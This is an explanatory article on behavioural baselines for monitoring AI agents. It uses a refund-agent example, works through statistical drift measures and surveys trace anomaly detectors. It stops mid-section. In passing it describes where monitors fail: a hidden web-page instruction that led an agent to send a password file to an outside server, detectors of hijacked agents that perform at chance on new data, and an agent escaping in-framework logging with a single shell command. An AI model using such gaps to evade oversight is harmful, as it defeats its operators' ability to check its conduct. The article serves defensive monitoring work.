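# Behavioural baselines for AI agents: monitoring decisions, considered alternatives and output bounds

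## What a behavioural baseline is and why access records fall short

A behavioural baseline describes how a person, machine or program normally acts. A monitor compares new behaviour with the baseline to find departures that deserve a closer look. Operators can learn an AI agent's baseline from past runs, write it in advance as rules, or do both. Security teams have kept such baselines for employees' accounts for more than a decade. Agents built on language models now do work in which a poor choice can cause harm even when the agent's access is ordinary, so some researchers want baselines that also cover what an agent decides, which options it weighed, and whether its outputs stay within expected limits.

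An agent is a language model that works towards a goal in several steps by calling software tools. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual parts as a language model for reasoning, a framework that runs the tools, and a control loop that passes prompts, tool calls and state between them. A tool call is one request by the agent to an outside program, with its arguments and result. A call to a payment tool, for instance, might take an order number and an amount as arguments and return a confirmation. A trace is the time-ordered record of a run, including messages, tool calls, results and whatever reasoning the developer chose to keep. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) formally defines a trace more narrowly, as a sequence of calls, each pairing a tool name with a set of arguments, followed by a final text response. Many models also write a chain of thought,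 which is text produced while working towards an answer or action. It reads like an explanation of what follows, but it may not reflect what produced the action.

A monitor receives traces as logs. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) surveyed 90 studies in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* and describe these logs as semi-structured. The logging framework fixes some fields, such as the model's identifier and the link between a step and the step that started it, while user questions, retrieved documents and model messages are free text. They sort the logs' contents into execution context, inputs and results, runtime metadata such as cost and delay, reasoning, and permissions. They also warn that a log can be very detailed and still lack the evidence a given analysis needs.

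### The origin in user and entity behaviour analytics

The practice of learning an account's habits and flagging departures comes from user and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA). *Protection of an information system by artificial intelligence* (2018) traces UEBA's foundations to online platforms such as Netflix and Amazon, which learned to categorise and predict user behaviour, and links its prominence in cybersecurity to a 2014 market guide from the consultancy Gartner. Earlier intrusion-detection systems had already kept statistical profiles of users, groups and remote hosts. UEBA appealed mainly as a way to detect insider threats. An employee who steals data, or an outsider with an employee's password, passes every credential check, so the only remaining clue is a change in the account's behaviour.

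Microsoft Sentinel, which collects and analyses an organisation's security logs, is a typical implementation. Microsoft's *Advanced threat detection with User and Entity Behavior Analytics (UEBA)* describes profiles of users, hosts, network addresses and applications. The software compares each activity with the past behaviour of the entity, its peers and the whole organisation, then scores it from 0 (benign) to 10 (highly abnormal). It identifies a user's peers from shared security groups and mailing lists, giving smaller groups more weight. An analyst can then search, for example, for failed sign-ins from a country where the user has never connected and the user's peers rarely do.

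The signals behind those scores are mostly about access. Microsoft's reference list covers the action performed, the application, browser, device and internet provider used, the country of connection and the resource accessed. Each signal has its own lookback period: 180 days to establish that a user has opened a resource for the first time, 10 days that the resource is uncommon for that user, and 7 days for a burst of similar operations. An access record is an entry of this kind, showing which identity reached which resource, by what operation, when and from where. Nothing on the list describes why somebody performed an operation or whether the result was any good.

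This limit made sense for human accounts, since a thief with a stolen password usually wants data that the password's owner does not open. It still had a drawback. *Protection of an information system by artificial intelligence* notes that people hesitate to take serious measures based on a black-box score without the chain of events that led to it.

### A refund agent, and three things to monitor

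Suppose an agent handles refund requests for an online shop and receives 1,000 a day. On an ordinary day it grants 400 full refunds, 200 partial refunds and 150 replacements, refuses 150 requests, and escalates 100 to a member of staff. Before each decision it reads one customer record and one order record, whichever option it then chooses.

Now suppose the numbers of full and partial refunds are swapped, so the agent grants 200 full refunds and 400 partial ones. Each day, 200 customers who would have got all their money back now get only part of it. The agent still reads 2,000 records and uses the payment tool 600 times, so an access baseline would not flag the change, even if the log also counted payment tool uses.

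| What the monitor watches | What it records for the refund agent | A fault that may appear only there |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Which customer and order records the agent opened, and when | The agent opens the records of customers who made no request |
| Decision | Which of the five options the agent selected for each request | Full and partial refunds change places |
| Output | The amount paid and the message sent | A "partial" refund exceeds the price of the order |

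A decision is the agent's choice of one action from those open to it. An output is what leaves the agent as a result, such as a sum of money, a message or a file. Where one ends and the other begins depends on how finely the operator divides the options. If "partial refund" is a single option, the amount is part of the output, but if the shop allows only refunds of a quarter, a half or three quarters, the amount is part of the decision. Faults in access, decisions and outputs can still occur separately. An agent can browse through strangers' files and settle every request correctly, which is one good reason to keep an access baseline after adding baselines for decisions and outputs. Options that the agent considered and rejected may not appear in the table at all, because an action not taken produces no tool call.

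### Why access records underdetermine decisions

An access record contains an identity, a resource, an operation, a time and perhaps a place. Several different decisions can require the same resources. A monitor can distinguish two events only if the records it receives about them differ, so no analysis of access records, however refined, can separate decisions that leave identical records.

Bayes' rule puts this in numbers. Write *r* for the access record and *d₁* and *d₂* for two decisions:

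P(*d₁* | *r*) / P(*d₂* | *r*) = [P(*r* | *d₁*) / P(*r* | *d₂*)] × [P(*d₁*) / P(*d₂*)]

The first fraction on the right measures how much more likely the record is under one decision than under the other. When both decisions produce the same reads, it equals 1. For the refund agent, the odds of a full over a partial refund are 40 to 20, or 2 to 1, and checking the access log doesn't change them, even with a year of such logs.

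The argument depends mostly on the claim about shared resources, which each operator has to check against its own systems. The example assumes that the claim is true. In a real shop, a replacement would probably involve the warehouse system and an escalation would add an entry to someone's queue, so access records would distinguish some of the five options. They would still not distinguish a full refund from a partial one, or a justified refusal from an unjustified one.

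Zheng and colleagues point out that a monitor that records only system calls and file access cannot distinguish an agent writing a data-analysis script from a compromised agent writing a malicious program. Simon Hunt, chief product officer of the security vendor Securonix, argues that a security team can learn from permissions whether an identity may perform an action, but little about whether the action makes sense in context. Securonix sells behavioural analytics, which gives Hunt an interest in this conclusion but does not affect the logic of his argument.

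*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that the decisions access records fail to distinguish can be harmful. The researchers ran 15 models on 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks, in which agents issue refunds, change bookings and process cancellations. A language model then checked the traces for unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, missing identity checks and circumvention of policy. Wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation across all the models, and an agent can make that mistake after opening the right records. The most recent models committed far fewer violations overall, and the model checking the traces can also make errors, so the finding is better evidence of what kind of fault to expect than of how often it occurs.

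For a sufficient record, *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) proposes "decision lineage", which covers what the agent observed, which action it proposed, the result of the policy check, which tool ran and what happened as a result. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a further difficulty in assembling such a record. An execution log shows what happened, but an auditor also needs to know why the action was authorised, and that rationale often sits in prompts and reasoning that the system discards when the task ends. The remaining evidence is scattered across agent and tool logs that share no identifier for the decision. In the refund shop, the payment log would hold the amount, the mail server the message and the agent's trace the customer's complaint, and all three would need the same request number before anyone could reconstruct the decision.

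Access records still have advantages. They add little expense, because organisations already collect sign-in and audit logs and each entry has only a few fields. They are also hard for an agent to misreport, because the operating system or the server writes them. Zheng and colleagues argue that logging code inside an agent's own framework relies on the agent to cooperate, and that a single shell command can escape it. They therefore record at the boundary where the agent's processes meet the operating system and the network. In three programming tasks, each run three times with and without their tool, the recording slowed the agent by between 0.4% and 4.9%. Access records are also less intrusive than full traces. A full trace may contain a customer's entire complaint, while an access record shows only that the agent opened the customer's file at 10:42.

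These are sound reasons to keep access baselines, but even an easily collected and trustworthy record of what the agent read does not contain its decision. Other records can resist tampering too, because that protection comes from where the recording takes place. Every refund passes through the payment system, which can log the amount where the agent can't alter it. Comparing that amount with the order price shows whether the refund was full or partial. Wang and colleagues call this kind of recording boundary interception, as opposed to instrumentation built into the agent's own software. It can recover many decisions, though seldom the reasons for them, and it requires storage and some loss of privacy.

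*AgentSight* goes beyond access monitoring by capturing both system events and the traffic between agent and model, and linking the two. In one test, a web page with hidden instructions led a programming agent to send the machine's password file to an outside server. The tool reduced 521 events to 37, and a second language model flagged the resulting sequence as inconsistent with the agent's stated goal. A baseline of network destinations alone might also have caught this, because the server was unfamiliar. But an agent that wrongly gives a customer half a refund need not contact an unfamiliar server, and access monitoring is least useful for such errors of judgement.

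### What strains an ordinary baseline

UEBA was developed around accounts that last for years and belong to people with habits. Agents differ from these accounts in how long they exist, how consistently they repeat their behaviour, how much they are allowed to do, and how much the meaning of an action depends on the actions before and after it.

An agent instance may start for one request and end minutes later, too soon to build up a history. Microsoft's lookback periods run from 5 to 180 days, and Microsoft's *anomalies reference* gives a training period of typically 7 to 21 days for a separate family of rule-based detections. If the refund shop gave each instance a fresh identity, everything an instance accessed would count as a first, and the system would raise at least 1,000 uninformative flags for first-time access a day. The natural remedy is to attach the baseline to the role, pooling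 all instances that share the same model, instructions and tools. That yields 1,000 decisions a day to learn from. However, pooling can hide one corrupted instance, because a single bad refund does not visibly move a daily share of 40%, so operators also need some check on individual runs.

Those runs vary even when nothing is wrong. Yagubyan gave six models 19 tasks, ten times each, with simulated tools that always returned the same result for the same input, so that all variation came from the models. Average similarity between runs, where 1 means identical, was 0.87 for the sequences of tool names and 0.69 for the arguments. Fewer than 5% of final texts matched word for word. Arguments varied more when instructions were vague, with a similarity of 0.52 on deliberately ambiguous tasks against 0.72 on the others. This is a single-author preprint on a small set of tasks, mostly with models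 from 2024 and 2025, but Rabanser and colleagues also found marked variation in newer models. They repeated each task five times, with the setting that controls random word choice at zero wherever the model allowed it. Agents tended to pick similar kinds of action in each run but varied the order, and whether they succeeded also varied.

Their measure of that instability is outcome consistency, which for a given task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of repeated runs in which the agent gets the task right. A refund agent that settles a request correctly in all five runs scores 1, and so does one that fails all five times. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three out of five give 0.04. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) stresses that consistency is independent of correctness, so a steady agent may be steadily wrong. Because runs can vary, the baseline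 has to describe normal behaviour as a range or a distribution rather than a single recorded run, and comparing final texts word for word is close to useless.

Permissions do little to narrow that range. An operator lets the refund agent grant anyone a full refund, because any request might deserve one, so a day with 1,000 full refunds would pass every permission check. Agents may also inherit the rights of the users they act for, and Hunt observes that they explore the limits of those rights much faster than a person could. Some signals that work well for people are also less useful for agents. TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, an opinion article by an executive of the security vendor Exabeam, notes that neither activity at 3 a.m. nor calls to dozens of services within seconds are suspicious in an agent. The article recommends baselines specific to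 each agent, but the ones it proposes consist largely of the applications an agent accesses, the interfaces it calls, the data it touches and the privileges it uses, so they would miss the swapped refunds.

Much of what an agent's behaviour means depends on the sequence of its actions. Suppose the refund agent sends a replacement for a broken kettle and, two steps later, refunds the kettle in full. Each action is normal on its own, but together they leave the customer with both the goods and the money. *TraceAegis* (2025), a system for detecting anomalies in tool-call traces, therefore looks for calls that break the expected order of the work and calls that are inconsistent in meaning. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) likewise argues that measurement should cover the entire course of a task as well as the final result.

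Variation between runs makes sequences harder to monitor, however. If agents often change the order of their steps while doing acceptable work, a baseline that flags every new sequence will produce many false alarms. Somebody has to work out which constraints on order matter. The refund agent can read either the customer record or the order record first, but it should read both before it pays.

### Why a baseline needs updating

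A baseline describes an agent in a particular setting, and both change. The operator may install a new model, rewrite the instructions or add a tool, and customers may return different goods after Christmas than in June. Suppose the shop starts replacing broken items it used to refund, so that replacements rise from 15% to 30% and full refunds fall from 40% to 25%. The old baseline would raise an alarm every day over behaviour that management had ordered, and staff would soon learn to ignore it. Recalibration, which means updating the baseline with newer data, is meant to prevent this. Microsoft's product recompiles its baseline each time it uses it. But Hunt points out that a departure from the baseline may also be misuse, a compromised agent or an accidental change in configuration. An update that accepts all recent behaviour as normal will accept those too.

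## How an agent's decisions are measured

A decision baseline gives the probability P(*a* | *s*) that an agent takes each available action *a* in a given situation *s*. Operators can estimate these probabilities by counting past decisions. If 100 customers have reported that a kettle arrived broken and the agent gave 62 of them a full refund, the estimate of P(full refund | broken kettle) is 0.62. The available actions may depend on the situation. For example, the agent can't send a replacement for a product that is out of stock.

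A cruder baseline counts all the day's decisions together, regardless of the situation. For the refund agent, it is the share of decisions that go to each of its five options on an ordinary day, including 40% full refunds and 10% escalations. These shares would reveal the swap of full and partial refunds, but they also depend on the customers. Escalations may fall because the agent has become less cautious or because the day's cases were easier.

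### The size of a change

On one day the agent escalates 40 of its 1,000 requests instead of the usual 100, and grants 460 full refunds instead of 400. The counts for the other three options are unchanged. If every request has an independent 10% chance of escalation, the daily number of escalations has a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.10 × 0.90), or about 9.5. The drop of 60 is about 6.3 standard deviations, so chance is a poor explanation for it.

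To compare all five shares at once, a monitor can use the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With *pᵢ* for the baseline share of option *i* and *qᵢ* for its share on the new day, the formula is:

D = Σ *qᵢ* ln(*qᵢ* / *pᵢ*)

Partial refunds, replacements and refusals add nothing, because their shares have not changed and ln 1 = 0. The remaining terms are 0.46 × ln(0.46/0.40) + 0.04 × ln(0.04/0.10), which sum to about 0.028 nats, the unit for divergences calculated with natural logarithms. Multiplying the divergence by twice the number of decisions gives the likelihood-ratio statistic, 2 × 1,000 × 0.0276, or about 55. It has 4 degrees of freedom, because any four of the shares determine the fifth. If neither the agent nor the cases had changed, the statistic would exceed 9.5 on about one day in twenty and reach 55 less than once in a billion days. The swap of full and partial refunds gives a larger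 divergence, 0.139 nats, and a statistic of 277.

These calculations treat the baseline shares as exact and the requests as independent, but neither is quite true. One faulty batch of kettles may bring in 50 similar complaints in a morning, so real daily counts vary more than the formula allows. Operators should therefore also look at how much the shares differed between past days. An option that never occurred in the baseline period has a *pᵢ* of zero, which makes the divergence infinite. The usual remedy is to give every option a small positive share.

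The result also depends heavily on the number of decisions. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a system for monitoring decisions by language models, uses a chi-square test to compare the most recent 50 decisions with reference shares. In a window of 50, the refund agent's altered shares would give a likelihood-ratio statistic of about 2.8, below the threshold of 9.5. Longer windows detect smaller changes but take longer to fill. Because testing window after window creates many opportunities for a false alarm, *SHIFT-JEV* sets its thresholds by simulation so that at most 5% of unchanged streams of decisions raise a false alarm.

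### Easier cases or a different agent

A statistic of 55 shows that the day was different. It does not show that the agent was. Suppose the shop's requests are of two types, and the agent treats each type in a stable way:

| Type of request | Ordinary day | The day in question | Share escalated | Share given a full refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 800 | 950 | 2% | 48% |
| Hard | 200 | 50 | 42% | 8% |

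For both types, the agent grants partial refunds in 20% of cases, replacements in 15% and refusals in 15%. On an ordinary day this produces 16 + 84 = 100 escalations and 384 + 16 = 400 full refunds. When only 50 hard requests arrive, the same behaviour produces 19 + 21 = 40 escalations and 456 + 4 = 460 full refunds. These are the figures that looked alarming, but P(*a* | *s*) has not changed.

A real fault could also produce the same totals. If the shop receives its usual 200 hard requests but the agent escalates 24 of them instead of 84, and gives 76 full refunds instead of 16, the day again ends with 40 escalations and 460 full refunds. Within the hard requests, however, the divergence is 0.44 nats and the statistic is about 177. Conditioning on request type removes the false alarm in the first case and strengthens the evidence of a fault in the second.

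Choosing what counts as the situation is the difficult part. A baseline with eight kinds of complaint, five price bands and three classes of customer has 120 combinations, and 1,000 requests a day average about eight per combination, too few to estimate five probabilities. With too few distinctions, a change in the cases looks like a change in the agent. If the agent labels requests as easy or hard, it may begin to label hard ones as easy, and its carelessness would then look like the effect of easier requests. Order value, product type and the customer's own choice from a complaint menu are safer labels because other systems record them.

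*SHIFT-JEV* measures changes in the cases separately. It calculates how far each new case lies from its nearest neighbours in a pool of reference cases, using only the text that describes the situation. If the decisions shift while the cases stay close to the pool, the agent is the more likely cause. A large distance is harder to interpret because unfamiliar cases may also lead to bad decisions.

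Operators can avoid the case-mix problem by giving the old and new versions of an agent the same stored requests. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deciding when language-model systems should answer, abstain or escalate, uses such a fixed set to estimate drift between versions. It defines drift as the probability that a request receives a different outcome. Comparing outcomes request by request also reveals changes that cancel out in the daily shares. If 30 customers move from full to partial refunds and 30 others move the other way, the shares stay the same, but 60 outcomes differ. As *RADE* points out, a changed outcome may be an improvement, and the measure misses a change in the content of an answer if its type stays the same. A stored set also goes out of date as customers bring new kinds of request, so *RADE* adds a second, fresh one.

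An agent's runs vary, so some outcomes will differ even without an update. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2023 comparison of model versions by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, in which the same version gave different answers to 2.8% and 7.0% of repeated questions. At 7%, replaying 500 refund requests through an unchanged agent would produce about 35 different outcomes. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) counts a difference as drift only when it exceeds the variation between independent runs of the original agent. Operators first need to measure that variation for their own agent by running the old version more than once on the same requests.

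### From single decisions to sequences

The situation includes what the agent has already done. Once it has replaced a broken kettle, the probability of a full refund should drop from 0.62 to nearly zero. For step *t* of a run, the baseline becomes P(*aₜ* | *s*, *a₁*, …, *aₜ₋₁*). The number of possible histories grows with every step, and most long runs occur only once. Few operators can therefore estimate this probability directly, so the available methods simplify the history.

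*Agent Drift* (2026) proposes an index of 12 measures, including a chi-square test on how often the agent uses each tool and an edit distance on its sequences of calls. The edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another. It is easy to compute, but it counts all edits equally. If the refund agent usually reads the order, reads the customer record and issues the refund, swapping the two reads gives a distance of 2. Skipping the customer record gives a distance of only 1, although it is the more serious departure.

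#### Rules from normal runs

*TraceAegis* tries to learn which differences in the order of tool calls matter. It uses only the tool names, inputs, outputs and order of calls, which a network gateway can record without access to the agent's prompts or reasoning. The software first uses normal runs to assign each tool to a level. Tools that appear in either order share a level, while a tool that consistently follows others goes below them. In the refund shop, the tools that read the order record and the customer record would share a level, with the payment tool below them. The software then splits long runs into short units, each following one path down the levels.

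A language model next writes a rule for each unit, stating the conditions under which the agent takes the final action. In the paper's clinic example, knee pain leads to an orthopaedic referral in one run and arm pain leads to the same referral in another, so the model merges them into a single rule that covers both symptoms. To check a new run, *TraceAegis* first looks for units that never occurred in normal runs. If it finds none, a language model judges whether the rule's conditions hold. This second check is closer to a decision baseline because it tests whether the action suits the case.

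*TraceAegis* tested its method on two simulated agents built for the study, one directing patients to clinic departments and one handling purchase requests for a car manufacturer. The study generated 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for each agent. Half of the abnormal runs followed an unfamiliar path, and the other half followed a familiar path to an unsuitable result, such as a psychiatric referral for back pain. The study compared five language models judging the runs directly with the same models used inside its method. It scored each approach by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged runs that are abnormal) and recall (the share of abnormal runs that are flagged).

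F1 rose from 0.850 to 0.965 on the clinic task with DeepSeek-V3, and from 0.648 to 0.936 on the purchasing task with GPT-OSS-120B. Much of this improvement came from the levels. Without them, F1 on the clinic task fell to 0.499 with GPT-OSS-120B and to 0.756 with DeepSeek-V3. On the purchasing task, *TraceAegis* was better at detecting steps in an unusual order than poor choices made in the usual order. It detected all 150 unfamiliar paths with every model, but only 64 to 130 of the 150 familiar paths with wrong decisions, depending on the model.

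All these anomalies were synthetic, as were those in a test at a technology company, where an internal team attacked an agent that searches code for vulnerabilities. *TraceAegis* detected 132 of 140 altered sequences in that test, but the paper gives no false-alarm rate for it. The benchmark figures imply equal numbers of normal and abnormal runs, which makes precision look much better than it would where faults are rare. Both simulated agents also followed fairly fixed workflows, which suits the method. The method would have fewer stable units to learn from if an agent solved each task differently.

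#### Detectors that learn from altered runs

Another approach is to show a model examples of good and bad runs. Bad runs with reliable labels are scarce, so Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, created them from successful runs in AgentBank, a collection that covers reasoning, mathematics, programming, web navigation and simulated household tasks. They changed one step in each run, then had a language model complete the rest consistently with the error. For the refund agent, this might mean changing "the kettle arrived broken" to "the kettle is unopened" at the third step and letting the model continue to an unjustified refusal. Because the researchers chose which step to change, they could label where the error began.

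The TrajBench dataset contains 31,742 altered runs and as many originals. The errors in the altered runs include failed tasks, wasted steps and continuing after the task has finished or become impossible. Human reviewers checked 500 samples and agreed with the labelled type of anomaly in 96.2% of them and with its labelled location in 94.5%. The researchers then trained a small, 4-billion-parameter model to give a verdict on a run and identify the first faulty step.

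On held-out runs, the detector reached a macro-F1 (the average of the scores for normal and anomalous runs) of 81.8%, compared with 70.4% for the best of four models not trained for the task. The detector identified the faulty step in 53.75% of cases, while none of the other models exceeded 9.1%. An answer counted as correct only if it described the faulty content as well as giving its position, because preliminary tests had shown that models often guessed the position. The gains are large, but the comparison models were weak, with 4 to 8 billion parameters and no examples to work from. The paper does not compare the detector with a leading large model.

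Training and test anomalies also came from the same process, so the detector may have learned to recognise traces of that process in a run. When the researchers left household tasks out of training, the detector still scored 83.1% on them, though its accuracy in finding the step fell from 52.5% with full training to 38.3%. The same method had produced the errors in those tasks, so changing the benchmark is a harder test. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports that detectors trained on one collection of hijacked agents performed at chance on another. Their AUROC, the probability of ranking a random bad run above a random good one, was between 0.473 and 0.520, where guessing gives 0.5. Detectors using the same representations reached 0.741 to 0.996 when trained on the second collection.

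*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) used normal runs for training and altered runs mainly for testing. The system compresses a sequence of steps into a short list of numbers, tries to reconstruct the sequence from that list, and compares the list with a similar summary of the task. A poor reconstruction suggests a disordered plan, while a large distance from the task summary suggests a plan for a different task. GPT-5 created the altered runs by inserting one to three unsuitable steps into normal ones. The system's F1 score was 0.88 on one dataset and 0.94 on the other. Large models acting as judges scored 0.85 to 0.95 overall, but took more than half a second per run, compared with 32 milliseconds for *Trajectory Guard*.

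Inserted steps make a run longer, so a detector can use length as a clue even though it has little to do with the quality of the plan. One of Advani's examples grows from four steps to six. Two outside collections, one of 3,802 attacks and one of 184 failures of multi-agent systems, avoid this problem, and the system flagged 86% and 92% of their runs, respectively. But neither collection contains normal runs, so these rates don't measure false alarms, and a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The system also performed worse on long runs, with an F1 of 0.87 for 11 steps or more, compared with 0.96 for two to five.

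Later work has examined errors that agents make on their own. *OpenClawBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 31,264 runs in which agents using six models attempted benchmark tasks with tools. Its annotations cover faults such as ignoring an error message or changing a record before resolving an ambiguity. In a sample of 300 runs, the annotations matched the final human verdict 93.3% of the time. A 12-billion-parameter detector trained on them reached an F1 of 0.729, against about 0.43 for GPT-5.4 without that training. Models without the training flagged 42% to 50% of runs, although only 14.8% carried an anomaly label. The scores are not directly comparable with those for TrajBench, but they suggest that errors nobody planted are harder to detect. Because the runs came from benchmark tasks, the results don't show how the detector would perform on an agent with real customers.

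Natural errors also often can't be traced to a single faulty step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed 596 failed customer-service runs to find the action after which success was no longer possible. Only 66 runs had such an action. In most of the others, the agent gave up while it could still have reached the goal, and by convention the point where it gave up was labelled as the faulty step. A rule that always named the last step matched the labels in 67% to 96% of cases on the test sets where such failures dominated, but it did little better than chance on failures with a verified decisive step. An altered run is built to have one known origin of error, so locating the error is a more clearly defined task than it is for many real failures.

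#### Runs as strings of four letters

*Your Agent Has a Genome* (Deng, 2026) reduces a run to a string of letters: X for exploring, E for executing, P for planning and V for verifying. A run that lists a directory, reads a file, edits it and tests the edit becomes X-X-E-V. Software assigns most letters from the tool calls, but P comes from a label that the agent's model supplies. The encoding makes it possible to compare runs that use different tools and to compute simple statistics, such as how often V follows E.

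Deng collected 347 real runs of a single agent over eight days in 2026, covering programming, web searches and document work, and 92.5% of them succeeded. The agent followed an executing step with verification only 2.1% of the time. The 42 runs with the pattern P-X-P, in which the agent plans, explores and plans again, succeeded 83.3% of the time, a result significant at the 5% level. This finding is weaker than it appears because there are 64 possible three-letter patterns and Deng describes no correction for testing many of them. With only 26 failures in the data, Deng's anomaly detector reached an F1 of just 0.17.

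Two broader patterns have better support. In 2,000 public runs of SWE-agent, a programming agent, successful runs moved from editing to testing more often than unsuccessful ones (54.2% of the time, compared with 28.1%). Their longest stretch of uninterrupted exploration was also shorter, averaging 4.8 steps compared with 11.0. These are correlations, and a difficult task could cause both long exploration and failure.

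Deng also built a program called Governor, which applies rules to the string after each tool call. For example, after 12 exploring steps in a row, it inserts a message telling the agent to stop and try another approach. The success rate rose from 88.1% in the 101 runs before deployment to 94.3% in the 246 runs after it, and average use of tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes, fell by 44%. Deng kept the agent's prompt fixed but did not assign tasks at random, and acknowledges that the tasks or the user's habits may have changed. The rise in success could also be due to chance. The corrected chi-square test that Governor uses for its own rules gives a value of about 3.1 for this rise, below the cut-off of 3.84.

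The paper offers two further comparisons, but neither establishes whether Governor helps. Runs with Governor succeeded more often than runs that relied only on the agent's built-in error recovery (94.3% against 89.6%), but these groups were not random either. Among runs after deployment, those that triggered a rule succeeded more often than those that did not (96.4% against 86.8%). But a run that fails in its first few steps cannot trigger a rule that requires 12 steps, so early failures fall into the group that triggered no rule, whether or not the messages help. The reported run lengths also need explaining, because the mean for the whole dataset is 8.7 steps, lower than the means both before deployment (22.2) and after it (14.0).

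For the refund agent, the four letters would omit most of what the shop wants to know. A full refund and a partial refund both produce X-X-E. The encoding can show that an agent is repeating steps or failing to check its work, but detecting that customers are getting too little money also requires a baseline of the actual options.

### Unusual decisions and wrong decisions

A baseline estimates how likely an agent is to take an action, not whether the action is right. Suppose a shop's agent has refused 99 of 100 refund requests for products more than a year old. A manufacturer then recalls a heater because it can catch fire, and the agent correctly refunds a customer who bought one 14 months ago. With an estimated probability of 1%, this decision looks highly unusual. Adding "product under recall" to the description of the situation would solve the problem in principle, but if this is the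 first recall, the shop has no past decisions to estimate the new probability from. An alert is reasonable here, as long as the reviewer can approve the refund and doesn't treat the alert as proof of an error.

In a similar case, an early rule of Deng's treated unusually long runs as a sign of trouble. Deng disabled it after finding that runs of more than 15 steps succeeded 97.4% of the time.

Now suppose that the agent misreads the shop's policy and refuses refunds on products bought with gift cards. It has done this in 97% of such cases, about 30 times a day, since the shop installed it. These refusals match the baseline, so an alert is more likely when the agent handles such a case correctly. Collecting more data makes the 97% estimate more precise but doesn't make the error easier to detect.

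Only 64 of the 660 runs that Naagarajan and Streif studied succeeded, so a baseline of the most common behaviour would have described failure. They built their baseline from successful runs alone, judging success by the final state of the database rather than by the agent's closing message. Their main detector measures how far the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, lie from those in successful runs. It achieved an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.716 for counting steps and 0.551 for comparing the text. The method requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial model often lack, and a way to tell afterwards which runs succeeded.

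A run's distance from successful runs is an imperfect sign of failure. Naagarajan and Streif set the threshold to flag 10% of successful runs. If 1% of all runs fail, they calculate a precision of 0.06. Out of 1,000 refund requests, 10 would fail, and the monitor would flag about 6 of those along with 99 of the 990 successes. They recommend using the distance score to decide which runs people should review first.

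The reverse mismatch, a correct result from a faulty process, was also fairly common in *OpenClawBench*. Of the 31,135 runs that passed the final check, 9.33% contained an annotated fault. If the refund agent pays the right amount without reading the order, a reference built from runs with correct outcomes may include the omission as normal behaviour. Defining normal behaviour by success corrects some of the errors of defining it by frequency, but it also includes runs that succeeded by luck.

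To find mistakes the agent makes often, the shop needs a standard that does not come from the agent's past decisions. It could write the gift-card policy as an explicit rule, or have staff judge a random sample of decisions, including those that raised no alert. If 3% of all decisions are wrongful gift-card refusals, a random sample of 20 decisions has a 46% chance of including at least one. Sampling 20 decisions a day for five days raises the chance to 95%. The reviewer must still know the policy well enough to recognise the mistake.

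## What it means for an agent to have considered an alternative

A decision baseline counts the actions an agent takes but not the options it turns down, although a manager reviewing a refusal may want to know whether the agent ever thought of sending a replacement. A considered alternative is an action the agent did not take but that influenced its choice. An operator can look for that influence in five ways, which often give different results for the same request.

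| Sense of "considered" | How an operator observes it | Access needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The option was available | Permissions, policy and stock at the time of the decision | None to the model | A few extra fields per decision |
| The agent wrote about it in its chain of thought | A search of the reasoning, usually by a second model | The full reasoning text | Storage and perhaps one extra model call per run |
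| The agent entered it in a structured record | A count of the relevant field | Control over the agent's instructions | Extra text in every run |
| The agent sometimes chooses it when the same decision is repeated | The share of repeats that end in each action | The ability to rerun the model from a saved state | Often 100 or more extra runs per decision |
| The model represented it internally | Measurements of the model's activations | The model's weights or activations | Preparation for each model, extra computation and specialist staff |

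Suppose a customer reports that a kettle arrived broken and the refund agent grants a full refund. If the shop could apply all five tests to the four remaining options, it might find the following:

| Option not taken | Available | In the chain of thought | In the record | Chosen in 100 repeats | Visible inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Yes | No | No | 24 | Yes |
| Partial refund | Yes | No | Yes | 6 | No |
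| Escalation | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 | Yes |
| Refusal | Yes | No | No | 0 | No |

Across the repeated runs, replacement is the main alternative to a full refund, yet the agent never mentions it. The agent does mention escalation, writing "I could pass this to a colleague, but the fault is clear", but never escalates in 100 attempts. The partial refund appears in the record but not in the reasoning, perhaps because the form asked for rejected options and the agent needed something to enter. An unavailable option can still count as considered in the other senses. For example, an agent that has not checked the stock may reason at length about a replacement that the shop can't send.

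### Available options and written ones

Availability is the easiest sense to establish because the evidence comes from the operator's systems. It is also the weakest, since the refund agent has four or five options for nearly every request, whether or not it thinks about them. It is mainly useful for explaining changes in the other measures. If replacements disappear from the agent's reasoning in a week when kettles are out of stock, the shortage explains the change, and nothing is wrong with the agent. The shop has to save the list of available options when the agent decides, because the stock may be different an hour later.

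A log of completed steps does not show which alternatives an agent considered. In scientific computing, for example, a model may decide which simulation to run next. Alnasir (2026) notes in *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* that a record of task B following task A does not show why B ran instead of C. According to Alnasir, a reproducible record needs at least the model version, the input, the decision rule or threshold, and the resulting branch, with a measure of confidence where the model's output is probabilistic.

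Finding alternatives in a chain of thought takes more interpretation. A search for "escalate" misses "pass this to a colleague", so most operators would need a second model to label the text. They would also need a rule for what counts as considering an option. "Escalation is not needed" mentions the option without weighing it, so an operator might count only passages that give a reason for or against. The rule and the labelling model have to stay fixed, or a change in labelling will look like a change in the agent. The method also requires the full reasoning text, because a summary may drop the options that the agent dismissed in half a sentence.

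### Structured records of options and reasons

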